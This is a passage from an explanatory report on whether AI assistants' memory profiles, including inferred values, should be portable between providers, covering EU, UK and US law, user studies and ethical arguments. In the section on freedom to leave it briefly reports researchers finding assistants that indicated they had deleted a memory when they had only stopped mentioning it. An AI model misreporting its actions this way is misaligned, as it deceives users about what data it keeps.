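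However, Article 6(9) applies only to services that the Commission has designated. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), dated 28 April, lists 23 designated services from seven companies. None is a virtual assistant, although the law can cover them. In an accompanying staff paper, the Commission said that no company had notified it of a virtual assistant that met the law's numerical thresholds. It promised to assess, as a priority, whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants. It does not appear to have designated any by early December 2026.

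Google Search is on the list, so users can already port their search history. The Commission also intends to apply the DMA to AI features that are integral to a designated service. The separate Gemini app is not on the list, and Hanna's chats there seem to fall outside Article 6(9).

Audience size is unlikely to be the obstacle. One threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function alone had 159.1 million there (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). A second threshold, the number of business users, is harder to apply to a chatbot. To meet the legal definition of a virtual assistant, software must also give access to other services or control connected devices. ChatGPT did not fit that definition well in 2022, but the Autorité de la concurrence now finds that some AI agents are becoming platforms through which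 people use other companies' services.

The 159.1 million figure comes from a different law, the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. As Vermeulen and Lemoine explain, OpenAI must now carry out risk assessments and submit to independent audits of the search function. The designation does not require OpenAI to let users move their profiles.

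Some respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted to extend the DMA's data-sharing duties to chat histories and even to model parameters. A smaller group, including gatekeepers and their affiliates, called for caution because they saw strong competition among AI services already. The Commission left the law as it was. *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes this as a choice to enforce existing duties before adding new ones. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, wanted the Commission to designate the dominant assistants immediately.

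The Commission's review of the DMA gives some idea of what designation might achieve. The Commission counted more than 40 companies, mostly small, that have built portability under the DMA into their products. It also found that users and small businesses often don't know what the law lets them do. In the model, a high s doesn't help someone who has never heard of the transfer tool. The Commission's favourable findings deserve more caution than its finding about low awareness, because it was assessing its own law.

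#### Opening Android to rival assistants

In July 2026 the Commission used another part of the DMA to order Google to open Android to rival AI assistants and share search data with competitors (Stan, *EU forces Google to open Android under Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Google has until July 2027 to give other assistants broader access to the phone (BNN Bloomberg, *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU over the future*, 2026). The search data will be anonymised, so it won't include anything like Hanna's profile.

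The Android order could raise vB, because an assistant that can use the phone's features is worth more, but it does not reduce c. If it raised the rival's value to Hanna from €25 to €28 a month, a year with the rival would be worth €96 more to her than a year with her old assistant, and she would switch even without transferring any entries. For people who mainly want an assistant to do things on their phones, the order could matter more than a portable profile.

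National regulators can also put pressure on companies through non-binding advice. In an opinion, France's Autorité de la concurrence encourages operators to promote portability and adopt open standards. The trade publication Forkast reports that the authority wants people to be able to change AI agents without losing significant information or functions.

### The Data Act

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets people obtain the data that their connected devices generate and send it to another company. The Act covers virtual assistants only insofar as they interact with such a device. If Hanna tells a smart speaker to dim the lights at ten every evening, the Act may cover the data about those requests, but it won't cover mortgage questions she types into a browser.

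The Act's preamble excludes information that a company infers or derives from the data, on the grounds that it results from additional investment. This exclusion reflects the economists' worry about incentives. The Act also bars DMA gatekeepers from receiving data through this route, so Hanna could not use it to send her speaker's data to Google.

Another part of the Act requires cloud providers to help customers switch. Software used over the internet can count as a cloud service, so an employer that pays for an assistant might use these rules to retrieve its staff's chats. However, it is uncertain whether a chatbot subscription qualifies. The Digital Omnibus could narrow the rules slightly because, according to the Data Transfer Initiative, it includes targeted exemptions for smaller businesses.

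### The British schemes

Britain has two new laws that could produce portability duties. One of them, the Data (Use and Access) Act, lets ministers create "smart data" schemes in sectors they choose. These schemes are modelled on Open Banking, which lets customers have their bank send their account data to another company. A government strategy in March 2026 made digital markets a priority, and in May the government said it would consult shortly on designing a scheme. In June it opened a consultation on intermediaries that would manage people's data for them, possibly with a public register of approved firms. Neither step requires an assistant company to transfer anything.

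The other law, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) set rules for individual companies with especially strong market positions. The CMA has proposed that Google keep its data-portability tool available in the UK and match any improvements it makes for the EU. The Data Transfer Initiative reported in June that the CMA expected the requirement to take effect within weeks.

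That requirement concerns Google's search business, which the CMA designated in October 2025. The designation includes the AI answers in search results but not the Gemini assistant, which the CMA said it would keep under review. British users would thus get whatever the DMA achieves for search data, but for now they share its main gap, the lack of coverage for assistants such as Gemini.

### American laws and bills

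In the United States, the states have acted first. Utah and South Dakota have each passed a Digital Choice Act, which takes effect in July 2026 in Utah and July 2027 in South Dakota. Both acts require social media platforms to support direct transfers of all of a user's data to other services, including the *social graph*, the record of whom the user is connected to. These laws were written for services like Facebook. An assistant that only answers Hanna's questions has no social graph and would be hard to call a social media platform.

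Similar bills in California and Virginia go further and include AI contextual data such as conversation histories. In June 2026 the Data Transfer Initiative listed neither bill as enacted and said the legislative process still had some way to go. It thought California's could become the most important of these laws because companies often apply the state's technology rules nationwide.

A right to conversation histories would give Hanna the Rotterdam email and her questions about mortgages. It might also give her the entry "puts family before career", depending on how a court read "contextual data". The assistant literally uses that entry as context, so she would have a better argument than under Article 20, where the entry has to count as something she provided.

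At the federal level, senators from both parties have reintroduced the ACCESS Act, which would make large platforms build interfaces for software acting on a user's behalf. Boulos (2025) supports such access rights in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, and works for Imbue, which makes tools for AI agents and would benefit from these rights. Boulos argues that competition law is not enough because it corrects the abuses of a monopoly, while companies across the industry commonly refuse access to data. Companies that make assistants could do the same. If they all withheld their conclusions about users, Hanna could choose among a dozen good assistants but would have to start again with each one.

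## Surveys of users and tests of access rights

Portability laws and transfer tools help only the people who use them. Hanna would have to know that her assistant keeps a profile and care enough about its contents to make a request. The company would also have to answer properly. Researchers have interviewed users about assistant memory, usually in small groups, and a few have sent companies real data requests.

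### What people believe about memory

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, mainly about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought memory lasted only for a single chat. Others thought their conversations went into the model's training data and became part of its general knowledge. A few more accurately described a system that summarises chats and stores the main points separately. Many said they didn't know how it worked, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

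People can usually edit their profile whether or not the company also trains its models on their chats, but these mistakes could discourage them from checking it. If Hanna believed that the assistant forgot everything after each chat, she would have no reason to open her memory settings. She would also see no point in deleting an entry about her money worries if she believed that the model had already been trained on them.

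DuckDuckGo, a search company that markets itself on privacy, found similar confusion in a much larger sample when it surveyed 1,944 US adults in June 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), most did not know that the majority of AI services train on users' chats by default. Yet DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026) reports that 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. DuckDuckGo benefits from worry about its rivals, and it did not weight the results from its online panel, so the percentages are only a rough guide to Americans in general.

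Good figures on how often people inspect or delete their memories are scarce. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users open their memory settings, and asked whether they had known about the feature and whether they planned to remove anything. They also offered 40 cents to anyone with at least one memory who pasted the list into the survey, which would have been a good test of how little money people will accept for sharing a profile. But the paper is about how personalization changes a model's answers, and it reports none of these results.

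### Comfort with inferred entries

*AI Never Forgets* (Chen, Molina and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the 20 ChatGPT users interviewed were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT remembered about them. Their surprise makes sense, since users seldom ask ChatGPT to save anything. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella examined 12,112 memories and found that ChatGPT had written 99.4% of them without being asked, an even higher share than Dash and colleagues had found.

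Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, studied how people react to inferences about them. They built a tool that reads a person's exported ChatGPT history, extracts facts from it, and draws conclusions from those facts. Each conclusion links to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States explored their results for about 15 minutes. Each then rated 12 conclusions, except for one person who had only 11, for a total of 215. Participants chose half of the conclusions they rated, and the tool selected the rest from those it had scored as most sensitive.

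Participants were mostly curious. They gave the inferences an average comfort rating of about 4 out of 5 and rated 77% of them as accurate, but 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one. About 10% of the inferences were both inaccurate and uncomfortable. In one case, a participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Another 7% of the inferences were accurate but exposed something the participant wanted to keep hidden.

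People's comfort with an inference depended on how surprising it was as well as how intrusive. On average, they rated their comfort at 3.17 for inferences they found intrusive but expected, and at 1.74 for those they found both intrusive and surprising. Hanna might not mind telling her assistant that she worries about money, but she might feel quite differently if she found that it had inferred this from the hour at which she asked about mortgages.

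Comfort also depended on who would use the inference and on its subject. These are the average ratings out of 5:

| Inferences about | AI platform, to improve chats | Advertisers, to target ads | Outside tools, to act for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| Interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| Relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

The table leaves out another assistant, the recipient that matters most for portability. Participants tended to see the AI platform as a partner they had chosen and advertisers as outsiders. By that reasoning, Hanna might be nearly as comfortable with Claude as with her old assistant if she moved the profile herself, but much less comfortable if her old provider sent it without asking her. The study didn't test this. Each question also paired a recipient with a purpose, so the ratings can't show whether people objected to the recipient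 or the purpose.

About half of the participants also found the idea of outside tools acting on their behalf too abstract to distinguish from advertising, and one asked during the survey what "third-party tools" meant. Their ratings of such tools are therefore a weak guide to what they would accept after using one.

The sample was small, young and very familiar with AI. People willing to load their whole chat history into a research tool may also worry less about privacy than most people do. But the tool selected inferences for their sensitivity in half the ratings, which probably made the average comfort lower than it would be for a random selection. The inferences came from the researchers' own system and may differ from those ChatGPT makes.

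### Whether people would move a profile

Many people already use several assistants. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 chatbot users in late 2025, recruited largely through Reddit. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about which assistants they used, 82.4% had used at least two in the previous six months. Of 49 switches to Claude, Gemini, Grok or Mistral, 40 were from ChatGPT.

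The evidence from Awan and colleagues doesn't fully support their conclusion that switching costs are negligible. Somebody who adds Claude for coding and keeps ChatGPT for everything else hasn't given up a profile. The survey asked people to rate nine reasons for choosing an assistant, such as price, speed and answer quality, but memory was not one of them. Reddit users who follow AI are also more likely than most people to try a new model for fun.

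*Large Language Lovers*, a 2026 study of people with AI companions, asks more directly about moving. One statement that participants could agree or disagree with was "I can bring my AI Companion to any AI platform." This measures whether people think a move is possible, not whether they want one, since someone who wants to move a companion could still disagree with the statement.

The most relevant comparison of transfer methods comes from social media. In *Escaping the Walled Garden?*, Jamieson and Yamashita (2023) had people compare two systems for porting a profile, one that transferred it directly and one that gave them access to the data. According to Buhayh and colleagues' summary, the study concluded that portability has to be context-specific to be empowering.

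For an assistant's profile, this could mean offering both methods. Hanna might let her diet and her preference for short answers go straight to Claude, but want to read anything about her job or family before it is sent. A participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues drew similar boundaries. Inferences about professional goals and interests could be used for personalization, the platform could see everyday tasks but not personalize from them, and nobody should have access to personal life "or rants".

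People who get their data from a company still have to make sense of it, and earlier research had found that the files can be overwhelming and hard to understand. For *Data Subjects’ Reactions to Exercising Their Right of Access*, Borem, Pan and colleagues (2024) therefore had 33 people explore their own exports from Amazon, Facebook, Google, Spotify or Uber and say what they hoped to learn from them. Hanna would face a similar task if she searched her chat archive for the reason her assistant labels her as anxious.

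Transfers between companies have been studied even less than exports. In *Data Portability between Online Services* (2021), Mager, Kuebler-Wachendorff and colleagues could find no empirical research on data moving from one provider to another. In a June 2026 conference talk, *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability*, Borem and Dusseault named three remaining barriers: tools that are hard to use, systems that don't work together, and companies that don't trust each other. They partly blame the lack of trust for the shortage of effective transfer options. Dusseault has a stake in the subject as the Data Transfer Initiative's chief technology officer, but the diagnosis fits the copy-and-paste methods assistants still rely on. If few people port their profiles today, poor tools may explain it as well as lack of interest.

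### What happens when people make a request

In field tests described in Consumer Reports' *Companies Make It Hard to Access Your Personal Data* (September 2026), a quarter of companies and a third of data brokers failed to fulfil requests for personal data under US state privacy laws. Data brokers collect and sell information about people who are usually not their customers, so they have little commercial reason to help them. AI assistant companies have more reason to help their users, although a user who requests all their data may be about to leave.

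If assistant companies failed as often as the ordinary companies in that test, Hanna would have a 75% chance of a proper answer from any one of them. If three companies held copies of her profile and their failures were independent, the chance that all three would answer properly would be 0.75³, or about 42%. Even a proper answer might include her messages but leave out the company's conclusions about her, which are what she wants, and she would have no easy way to notice.

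No one seems to have published a test of whether the makers of AI assistants include the assistant's inferences about a user when they answer an access request. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) covers requests to seven large online services, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook, and compares the responses with the companies' privacy policies. It deals with their services in general, so it doesn't show what they would send someone who asked for an assistant's memory.

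The nearest equivalent is *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of memory in commercial AI agents. The researchers used each product's own deletion controls, such as the "delete all" option in Microsoft's Copilot, and classed any memory that those controls could not delete as internal memory. A formal erasure request may be the only way to delete internal memory, and nobody has shown how well such requests work.

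A proper test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could open accounts for invented people, have each one send an email like Hanna's about Rotterdam, and later ask the company for all the data it holds. They would also ask the assistant for career advice. If it advised putting family first but the company's response didn't mention that preference, the response might be incomplete. The assistant could also have inferred the preference from the old email when asked, so the researchers would need to repeat the question after deleting that chat.

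### Why concern seldom leads to action

Privacy researchers use the term *privacy paradox* for the gap between people's stated concern about their data and what they do about it. California seems to offer an example. Residents can tell data brokers to delete their information, but close to 150 of roughly 570 registered brokers reported receiving no deletion requests, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026). The state's privacy agency has been sending staff to farmers' markets to tell people that they have this right.

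People make few requests partly because companies make the right hard to use. The Markup and CalMatters, two news organisations, showed that code on brokers' websites could make it harder for Californians to have their data removed. The Markup's *It’s easier for Californians to escape data brokers following a Markup investigation* (2026) reports that much of that code has since disappeared. A Stanford study, *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI*, found that most brokers ignored disclosure rules and added friction to the request process. Stanford HAI's *Companies That Buy and Sell Your Data* (2026) reports that some also failed to disclose how many requests they had received, so the official counts are incomplete. Low numbers of requests are therefore weak evidence of how much people care.

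People may also have decided that a more useful assistant is worth some loss of privacy. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, the more useful people found an inference, the more comfortable they were with it. One participant would accept feeling "a little creeped out" if the assistant saved time. Even the nine participants with the highest general concern about privacy gave the AI platform's use of inferences about them an average comfort rating of 3.56. Somebody can worry a great deal about advertisers and still want an assistant to remember things.

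A user's failure to delete an entry is a poor substitute for consent. If Hanna never deletes "anxious about money", she may be happy with the entry or may not know that it exists, and the company can't tell which. A general agreement at sign-up is not much better, because she would be agreeing to conclusions that the assistant has not yet drawn.

Consent means more when people give it for a particular entry and can see the evidence for that entry. Participants in that study used the messages behind an inference to work out whether the tool had misread the context or made something up. One complained that the tool had treated a single request as a habit: "I only asked you one time." Hanna could judge "puts family before career" in the same way if she saw the Rotterdam email next to it.

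Reviewing entries during a transfer should be manageable. Users in Garimella's collection who had any memories averaged about 16 each, so a review at half a minute per entry would take about eight minutes. Asking permission for every later use is much less practical. An assistant that asked ten times a day would ask Hanna more than 3,600 questions a year, and she would probably soon approve them without reading.

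Most decisions will therefore depend on a default, and users disagree about what it should be. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of chatbots that people built for emotional support, one participant stressed that keeping every memory was important. Another wanted to block certain memories and restore them later. A company that kept everything would serve the first participant well but could sometimes upset the second.

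Hanna's consent also can't cover the other people in her profile, such as her children and colleagues, who aren't asked when she pastes entries about them into Claude. Garimella found identifying information about somebody else in 5.8% of memories, from more than a quarter of users. It included children's names and ages, and co-workers' opinions of the user.

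## Arguments over whether a model of someone's values should travel

Surveys can show what people will accept, but not whether a guess about someone's values should be transferred to another assistant. Writers on both sides have argued that question from principle, and many of their arguments hold for some kinds of entry but not others. Two of Hanna's entries are useful for testing them. "Likes short answers" rests on many observations, while "puts family before career" rests on a single email.

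### Control over one's own description

Riley (2025), who heads the Data Transfer Initiative, argues in *We Need to Control Personal AI Data* that people should control the personal data companies use to tailor AI to them. Riley says this control requires both a right to transfer the data elsewhere and a right to delete it. Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia (2026), in *Memory Belongs to the User*, make a similar case based on ownership. They add that users currently have no way to prove that a company has deleted a memory.

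The first premise also has philosophical support. In *The Importance of Forgetting*, Basu (2022) argues that everyone has a fundamental interest in shaping their identity and how they present themselves, and that this interest extends to what others believe about them. A profile may not be a belief, but it affects how an assistant treats Hanna much as a belief would.

This interest gives Hanna a say over her description, but it doesn't make her version accurate. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, accept that people may have good reasons to reshape a profile, such as avoiding discrimination, but point out that a false body weight in it could affect medical advice. Hanna's preference for short answers raises no such conflict, because she is the best judge of it and nobody else relies on it. For the value the assistant inferred, control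 gives her at least as strong a claim to block the transfer as to allow it. Riley's definition of personal data, like the one in the Data Transfer Initiative's 2024 essay, doesn't clearly cover a conclusion the assistant drew about Hanna and never showed her.

### Freedom to leave

Riley also argues that unhappy customers keep companies responsive by switching, so profiles should be portable to prevent lock-in. Lena Slachmuijlder, a peacebuilding adviser writing for Tech and Social Cohesion, calls the freedom to leave "a safety feature", because chatbot safety ratings are of little use to people who can't realistically switch.

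This argument requires only that leaving be easy enough, and in the simple switching model a partial transfer was often sufficient. Riley acknowledged in August 2025 that lock-in was not yet a significant barrier. Hanna could replace "likes short answers" by typing one sentence, so losing it would hardly stop her from switching. She would be just as free to leave without "puts family before career", and losing a mistaken entry might be a benefit of switching.

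Users who leave an assistant should also be free to take nothing with them and have the old copy of their profile deleted. But in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology reports that she and her colleagues found assistants sometimes indicated that they had removed a memory when they had only stopped mentioning it. One reader tried to reproduce this in ChatGPT and couldn't, so it may not happen consistently.

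### Continuity for people who must keep explaining themselves

*The Future of Personal AI*, the report of a Stanford workshop, argues that care and teaching depend on knowing a person's history, but that the records now sit in separate systems. Patients and pupils therefore have to repeat their history and connect the records themselves, often while ill, changing schools or under stress. A portable memory would spare them that work.

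The report gives two invented cases. Alice moves from one maths program to another with a record of her skill ratings, which are 0.92 for linear equations and 0.48 for word problems. Ethan's family moves to a new state, and his new clinic receives only his vaccination history.

Both records contain dated facts or measurements, and neither includes a guess about what the child cares about. These cases therefore support moving a vaccination history much more than they support moving "puts family before career". Values do matter in medicine, though. A patient with advanced cancer may have told three different services that she would rather be at home than have more treatment, and she has a strong case for having that statement passed on in her own words. If an assistant had inferred the same preference from her missed appointments, it might be wrong, because she may have missed them for lack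 of transport.

A preference for short answers could matter more to somebody recovering from a concussion than it does to Hanna. They may struggle to read long replies, and shouldn't have to explain this to every clinic's chatbot.

### Copied mistakes

*The Future of Personal AI* itself warns that inaccuracies could spread from one system to another. The full objection is that moving inferred values makes mistakes harder to challenge, because an assistant rarely gets a chance to test an inference about values, the inference often loses its source when it moves, and the next assistant then treats it as established.

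Copying an entry from one assistant to another can make it look better supported than it is. Suppose "puts family before career" is true of half of all users, and an assistant draws this conclusion about 70% of the people it fits and 30% of the people it doesn't. When one assistant draws it about Hanna, the chance that it is right is 70%. If a second assistant reaches the same conclusion from separate evidence, the chance rises to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. A third raises it to about 93%. But if the second and third assistants copied the first, the chance is still 70%, and nobody can tell from three identical entries whether they were copied.

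Facts can be wrong in the same way. Ethan's sample record in *The Future of Personal AI* is marked "confirmed" and last updated in February 2026, yet it lists a flu vaccination in October 2026. This is presumably a typo, but a clinic that automatically imported such a record could skip a dose.

A preference can also change meaning even when it is copied correctly. Frazier and Joseph imagine one assistant recording that a user prefers emails that get to the point quickly, and another taking this to mean that the user ignores email niceties. If an assistant misread "likes short answers" this way, Hanna would notice as soon as she read a rude draft. She might never notice a mistake about her values, because the main effect would be that the assistant left out useful advice, such as a suggestion to ask whether she could do the Rotterdam job partly from home.

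The reply is that leaving an inference out of the transfer doesn't prevent the mistake. Claude drew the same conclusion when it received the reason Hanna gave in her email. A transfer may also be the first time she reads the entry. The objection is therefore strongest against moving an inferred value without including its source or showing it to her.

### Preferences that an assistant helped to form

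A subtler objection applies even when the entry is accurate:

1. People often come to want what is available and familiar to them.
2. An assistant that uses a profile affects which options its user sees and how attractive they look.
3. After long use, some of the user's preferences are partly the assistant's work, but the profile records them as the user's own.
4. A new assistant that receives the profile will tend to offer the same options.

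If this is right, the old assistant can keep influencing Hanna after she leaves it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, defend the first two premises with evidence from psychology and economics. They argue that preferences change over time and that people form them partly through interaction, including with AI. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) warns that an AI system that optimises for someone's current preferences may shift them in undesirable ways. The last premise applies this concern to moving a preference profile between assistants.

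Philosophers call preferences that have adjusted to limited options *adaptive preferences*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* gives Jon Elster's example of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides it doesn't want them. It also describes Martha Nussbaum's example of Vasanti, a poor woman in India who regarded her husband's violence as painful but part of a woman's lot.

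Hanna's case is far milder, but the mechanism could be similar. Suppose her assistant stores "puts family before career" and, for a year, answers her questions about work by suggesting part-time jobs near her home. She stops considering other work and comes to prefer those jobs. The entry is now more accurate than when the assistant wrote it, and her recent choices would appear to confirm it.

Kanwal and Tran do not treat influence as bad in itself, since no system people use regularly can avoid it. Friends and employers also change what people want. Leaving the entry behind could stop the next assistant from narrowing Hanna's options for the same reason, but it wouldn't restore her old preferences, because she would still have the new ones.

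How a preference changed also matters. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that people have preferences about what changes their preferences. They generally welcome self-development, which they choose, and object to manipulation, which someone else does without their permission. Hanna may be glad that an assistant taught her to enjoy cooking lentils and angry that it stopped mentioning promotions. Her taste for short answers may also have grown because the assistant kept giving them, but she can reverse that whenever she wants more detail.

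Nobody has measured how strongly a profile shapes its owner's values. The eight-week persuasion experiment found only a small effect from covert argument, but it didn't test what happens when an assistant leaves options out.

### The worth of a fresh start

Basu mainly argues that people sometimes have a duty to forget. Other people's accounts of us help make us who we are, and an outdated account can prevent us from changing, so those who hold one should let it go. Basu's example is parents who still think of their child according to the story they had in mind before the child came out. Old evidence about a person also predicts less about them now, which is a practical reason to forget it.

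The law already limits where some information can travel without destroying it. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Mario Costeja González could ask Google to remove links to old newspaper notices about his debts from searches for his name, though the notices themselves could stay online. Many countries also let people stop disclosing convictions after a period without reoffending, often with exceptions for work with children.

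Basu distinguishes three kinds of forgetting: erasing a memory, letting it fade into an archive, and keeping it from being used for other purposes. A company could do any of these with a profile entry, but each transfer makes erasure harder. American juvenile courts once destroyed records so that young people could begin adulthood without them. Now several agencies with different rules often hold copies of juvenile records, and expunging one copy may leave the others. Hanna would have the same problem if copies of her profile were in two assistants and a file on a laptop.

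Basu accepts that the duty to forget can be outweighed. The New Republic, which describes a "right to a dynamic identity", gives the example of a man in his forties with recent drink-driving offences. He can't credibly claim to have left behind a drink-driving arrest from his youth. A fresh start is also worth less to people who don't want one. Hanna, for example, would gain nothing from an assistant that forgot her diet.

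One answer is to let entries expire. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes AI memory that fades with time and is easy to reset, arguing that people forget by default and AI systems don't. It presents the benefits as a hypothesis to test. Expiry would affect Hanna's two entries differently. Each time she stops a long reply, she adds evidence for "likes short answers", so that entry can stay current. But she may not face another choice like Rotterdam for ten years, and by then her children could have left home. Without an expiry date, "puts family before career" would still be in her profile, and no ordinary chat would have corrected it.

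*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises the problem that someone's values can change, through drift or a deliberate decision, without becoming better informed. An assistant then can't say whether the old or new values were right. But a profile that keeps the old values without a date favours them by accident.

### A portable dossier

"A portable profile is also a portable dossier," Slachmuijlder writes. The argument is that a profile is useful to a new assistant because it is short, readable and revealing, which also makes it useful to a soldier at a checkpoint or a violent partner. For some people, exposure could lead to arrest or injury, which no later correction can undo. They may be safer without a profile.

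Filters help only if they flag information that is sensitive where the user lives. The Center for Democracy and Technology's Selective Memory tool uses keywords and patterns to flag subjects such as health, money and location. Slachmuijlder points out that in places such as Goma or Aleppo, ethnicity, religion or attendance at a protest may be more dangerous to reveal. Local groups could add these subjects because the tool is open source, but users have to install Python and review conversations one at a time.

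A direct transfer avoids leaving a file on the phone, but the destination still matters because governments can demand data from the new company too. That risk is a strong reason to let people choose an assistant without memory. Slachmuijlder cites an assistant for young peacebuilders that keeps nothing after a session ends.

An entry such as "puts family before career" could show an interrogator whom to threaten, while "likes short answers" would be of little use. Even a false inference can be dangerous, because the police may act on an entry about somebody's politics without checking it.

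A milder version of the problem affects everyone. Bogen told Axios in August 2026 that the more information a system has about people, the more naturally it can make "escalating requests for private details". A company that receives a full profile could start making those requests on the first day.

### Other people's secrets

The last objection is that Hanna may have no right to send her whole profile, because she can't consent for the other people in it. Bogen lists family dynamics and interpersonal disputes among the subjects companies have an incentive to collect information about. Frazier and Joseph worry that an assistant briefing its replacement could leak an employer's confidential information, and that a colleague or spouse might add entries without the user's knowledge.

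Taken literally, this objection would forbid ordinary conversations, such as telling a new doctor about a mother's illness or a new friend about an old friend. Sharing information is appropriate when it suits the new purpose, so the objection usually justifies removing details rather than blocking the transfer.

The evidence for a preference can include information about other people, even when the preference itself names nobody. "Likes short answers" involves only Hanna, but the evidence for "puts family before career" includes the children's bedtimes and an email exchange with her boss. Moving the source along with the inference, as proposed in reply to the objection about copied mistakes, would therefore also move information about the children and the boss. Hanna could avoid this by reading the email before the transfer and sending only a short note saying where the conclusion came from.

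### Stated data, endorsed inferences or nothing

Few of these arguments support moving everything or banning transfers altogether. Three rules lie between those positions, and they treat Hanna's entries quite differently.

| Rule | Likes short answers | Puts family before career | Plans to resign in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move stated data only | Stays, but Hanna can type it in | Stays, but the email behind it may move | Moves |
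| Also move inferences that the user endorses | Moves if she confirms it | Moves if she confirms it | Moves |
| Move nothing by default | Stays unless she selects it | Stays unless she selects it | Stays unless she selects it |

#### Stated data only

Shah and colleagues designed their Human Context Protocol along these lines. A similar view underlies me.md, an open protocol for personal files owned by the people they describe. Its documentation rejects any "hidden psychological profile" and says that "a small and true file is better than a large and speculative one."

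This rule keeps most guesses about character out of the transfer. But the fact that Hanna stated something doesn't reliably show that it is true or safe to transfer. The rule would allow the transfer of her most dangerous secret but block her harmless preference for short answers. It could also allow the transfer of the reason she gave her boss for refusing Rotterdam, which may be misleading.

#### Inferences the user endorses

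An essay in Techdirt (2023) proposes a "curation right" that would let people decide which insights about themselves to share. This fits Harry Frankfurt's influential theory of autonomy, which holds that a desire is truly a person's own if they wholeheartedly want to act on it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, 2003). By this standard, an assistant's guess about Hanna could become part of her own account of herself once she endorsed it.

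The objections to Frankfurt's theory also apply to a confirmation button. To "identify" with a desire can mean admitting that one has it or approving of it. Frazier and Joseph describe an assistant that notices its user going to the pub after long days of meetings and starts booking a table for them, although the user wants to drink less. If asked to confirm the habit, the user would have to say it is real. A transfer tool should therefore ask both whether an entry is true and whether the new assistant should act on it.

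Another objection is that whatever distorted a desire may also have distorted the person's judgement of it. A year of advice based on the entry "puts family before career" could make Hanna more likely to approve it. If she needs a further judgement to check her approval, that judgement will need checking too, and so on without end. John Christman and others respond by asking how the person came to have the desire. A transfer tool can help a little with this by showing her the Rotterdam email and the date.

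The wording of the question also matters because asking people about their preferences can change them, as Kanwal and Tran point out. Almost any parent is likely to say yes to "Do you put family before career?" It would be better to show Hanna the email and ask what, if anything, a new assistant should learn from it. If she writes her own sentence, it counts as stated data, and there is then little difference between the first two rules.

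Some people would sincerely endorse an entry in their profile that troubles other people. Thomas Hill's "Deferential Wife" willingly moves to a new city for her husband's job and gives little weight to her own friendships and wishes. Philosophers disagree about whether she is autonomous. Marilyn Friedman and Andrea Westlund argue that people can autonomously hold preferences like hers if they have reflected on them critically or can answer for them to others. A software company is badly placed to overrule her, so it should let her move the entry. The new assistant can still mention a good job in her own city when she asks about work.

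#### Nothing by default

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, argue that an assistant shouldn't keep information just because it needed it during a conversation. They collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had wanted an AI to forget something, and sorted the information into 15 categories. Some, such as moments of emotional vulnerability, aren't on the usual legal lists of sensitive data. The researchers then built a tool that lets users choose which categories of conversation to keep out of memory, and make exceptions. Fifteen people who tried it described it as more usable and trustworthy than deleting memories later. Everyone in both studies had already wanted an AI to forget something, so the results don't show what most users would choose.

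The same reasoning applies to transfers, since an entry that was useful to the old assistant may not be useful to the new one. The default also protects people who click through a transfer without reading. However, it is hardest on people with the best reasons to want continuity, such as someone seriously ill who may not have the energy to go through a list. Frazier and Joseph imagine a user who tells an assistant to forget a peanut allergy, later forgets doing so, and ends up in hospital after the assistant orders lunch. Castro (2026), in *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*, argues more generally that consumers strongly favour systems that remember their preferences.

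Moving no profile is also less neutral than it seems. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers a rule under which an AI may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might have. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes this test, so the rule would often recommend it. An empty profile has a similar advantage in theory, but the new assistant will start guessing Hanna's preferences in her first chat.

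The best of these rules is to move nothing until Hanna chooses it, as long as choosing is easy. The transfer tool could list allergies first and let her accept habits such as short answers as a group, because she would soon notice a mistake. It should show her inferred values one at a time, with the evidence for each, and leave behind any she skips. If she skipped "puts family before career", she would lose little, because the new assistant can ask what matters to her when she next gets a job offer.

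## Designs for deciding who may read, edit and audit a profile

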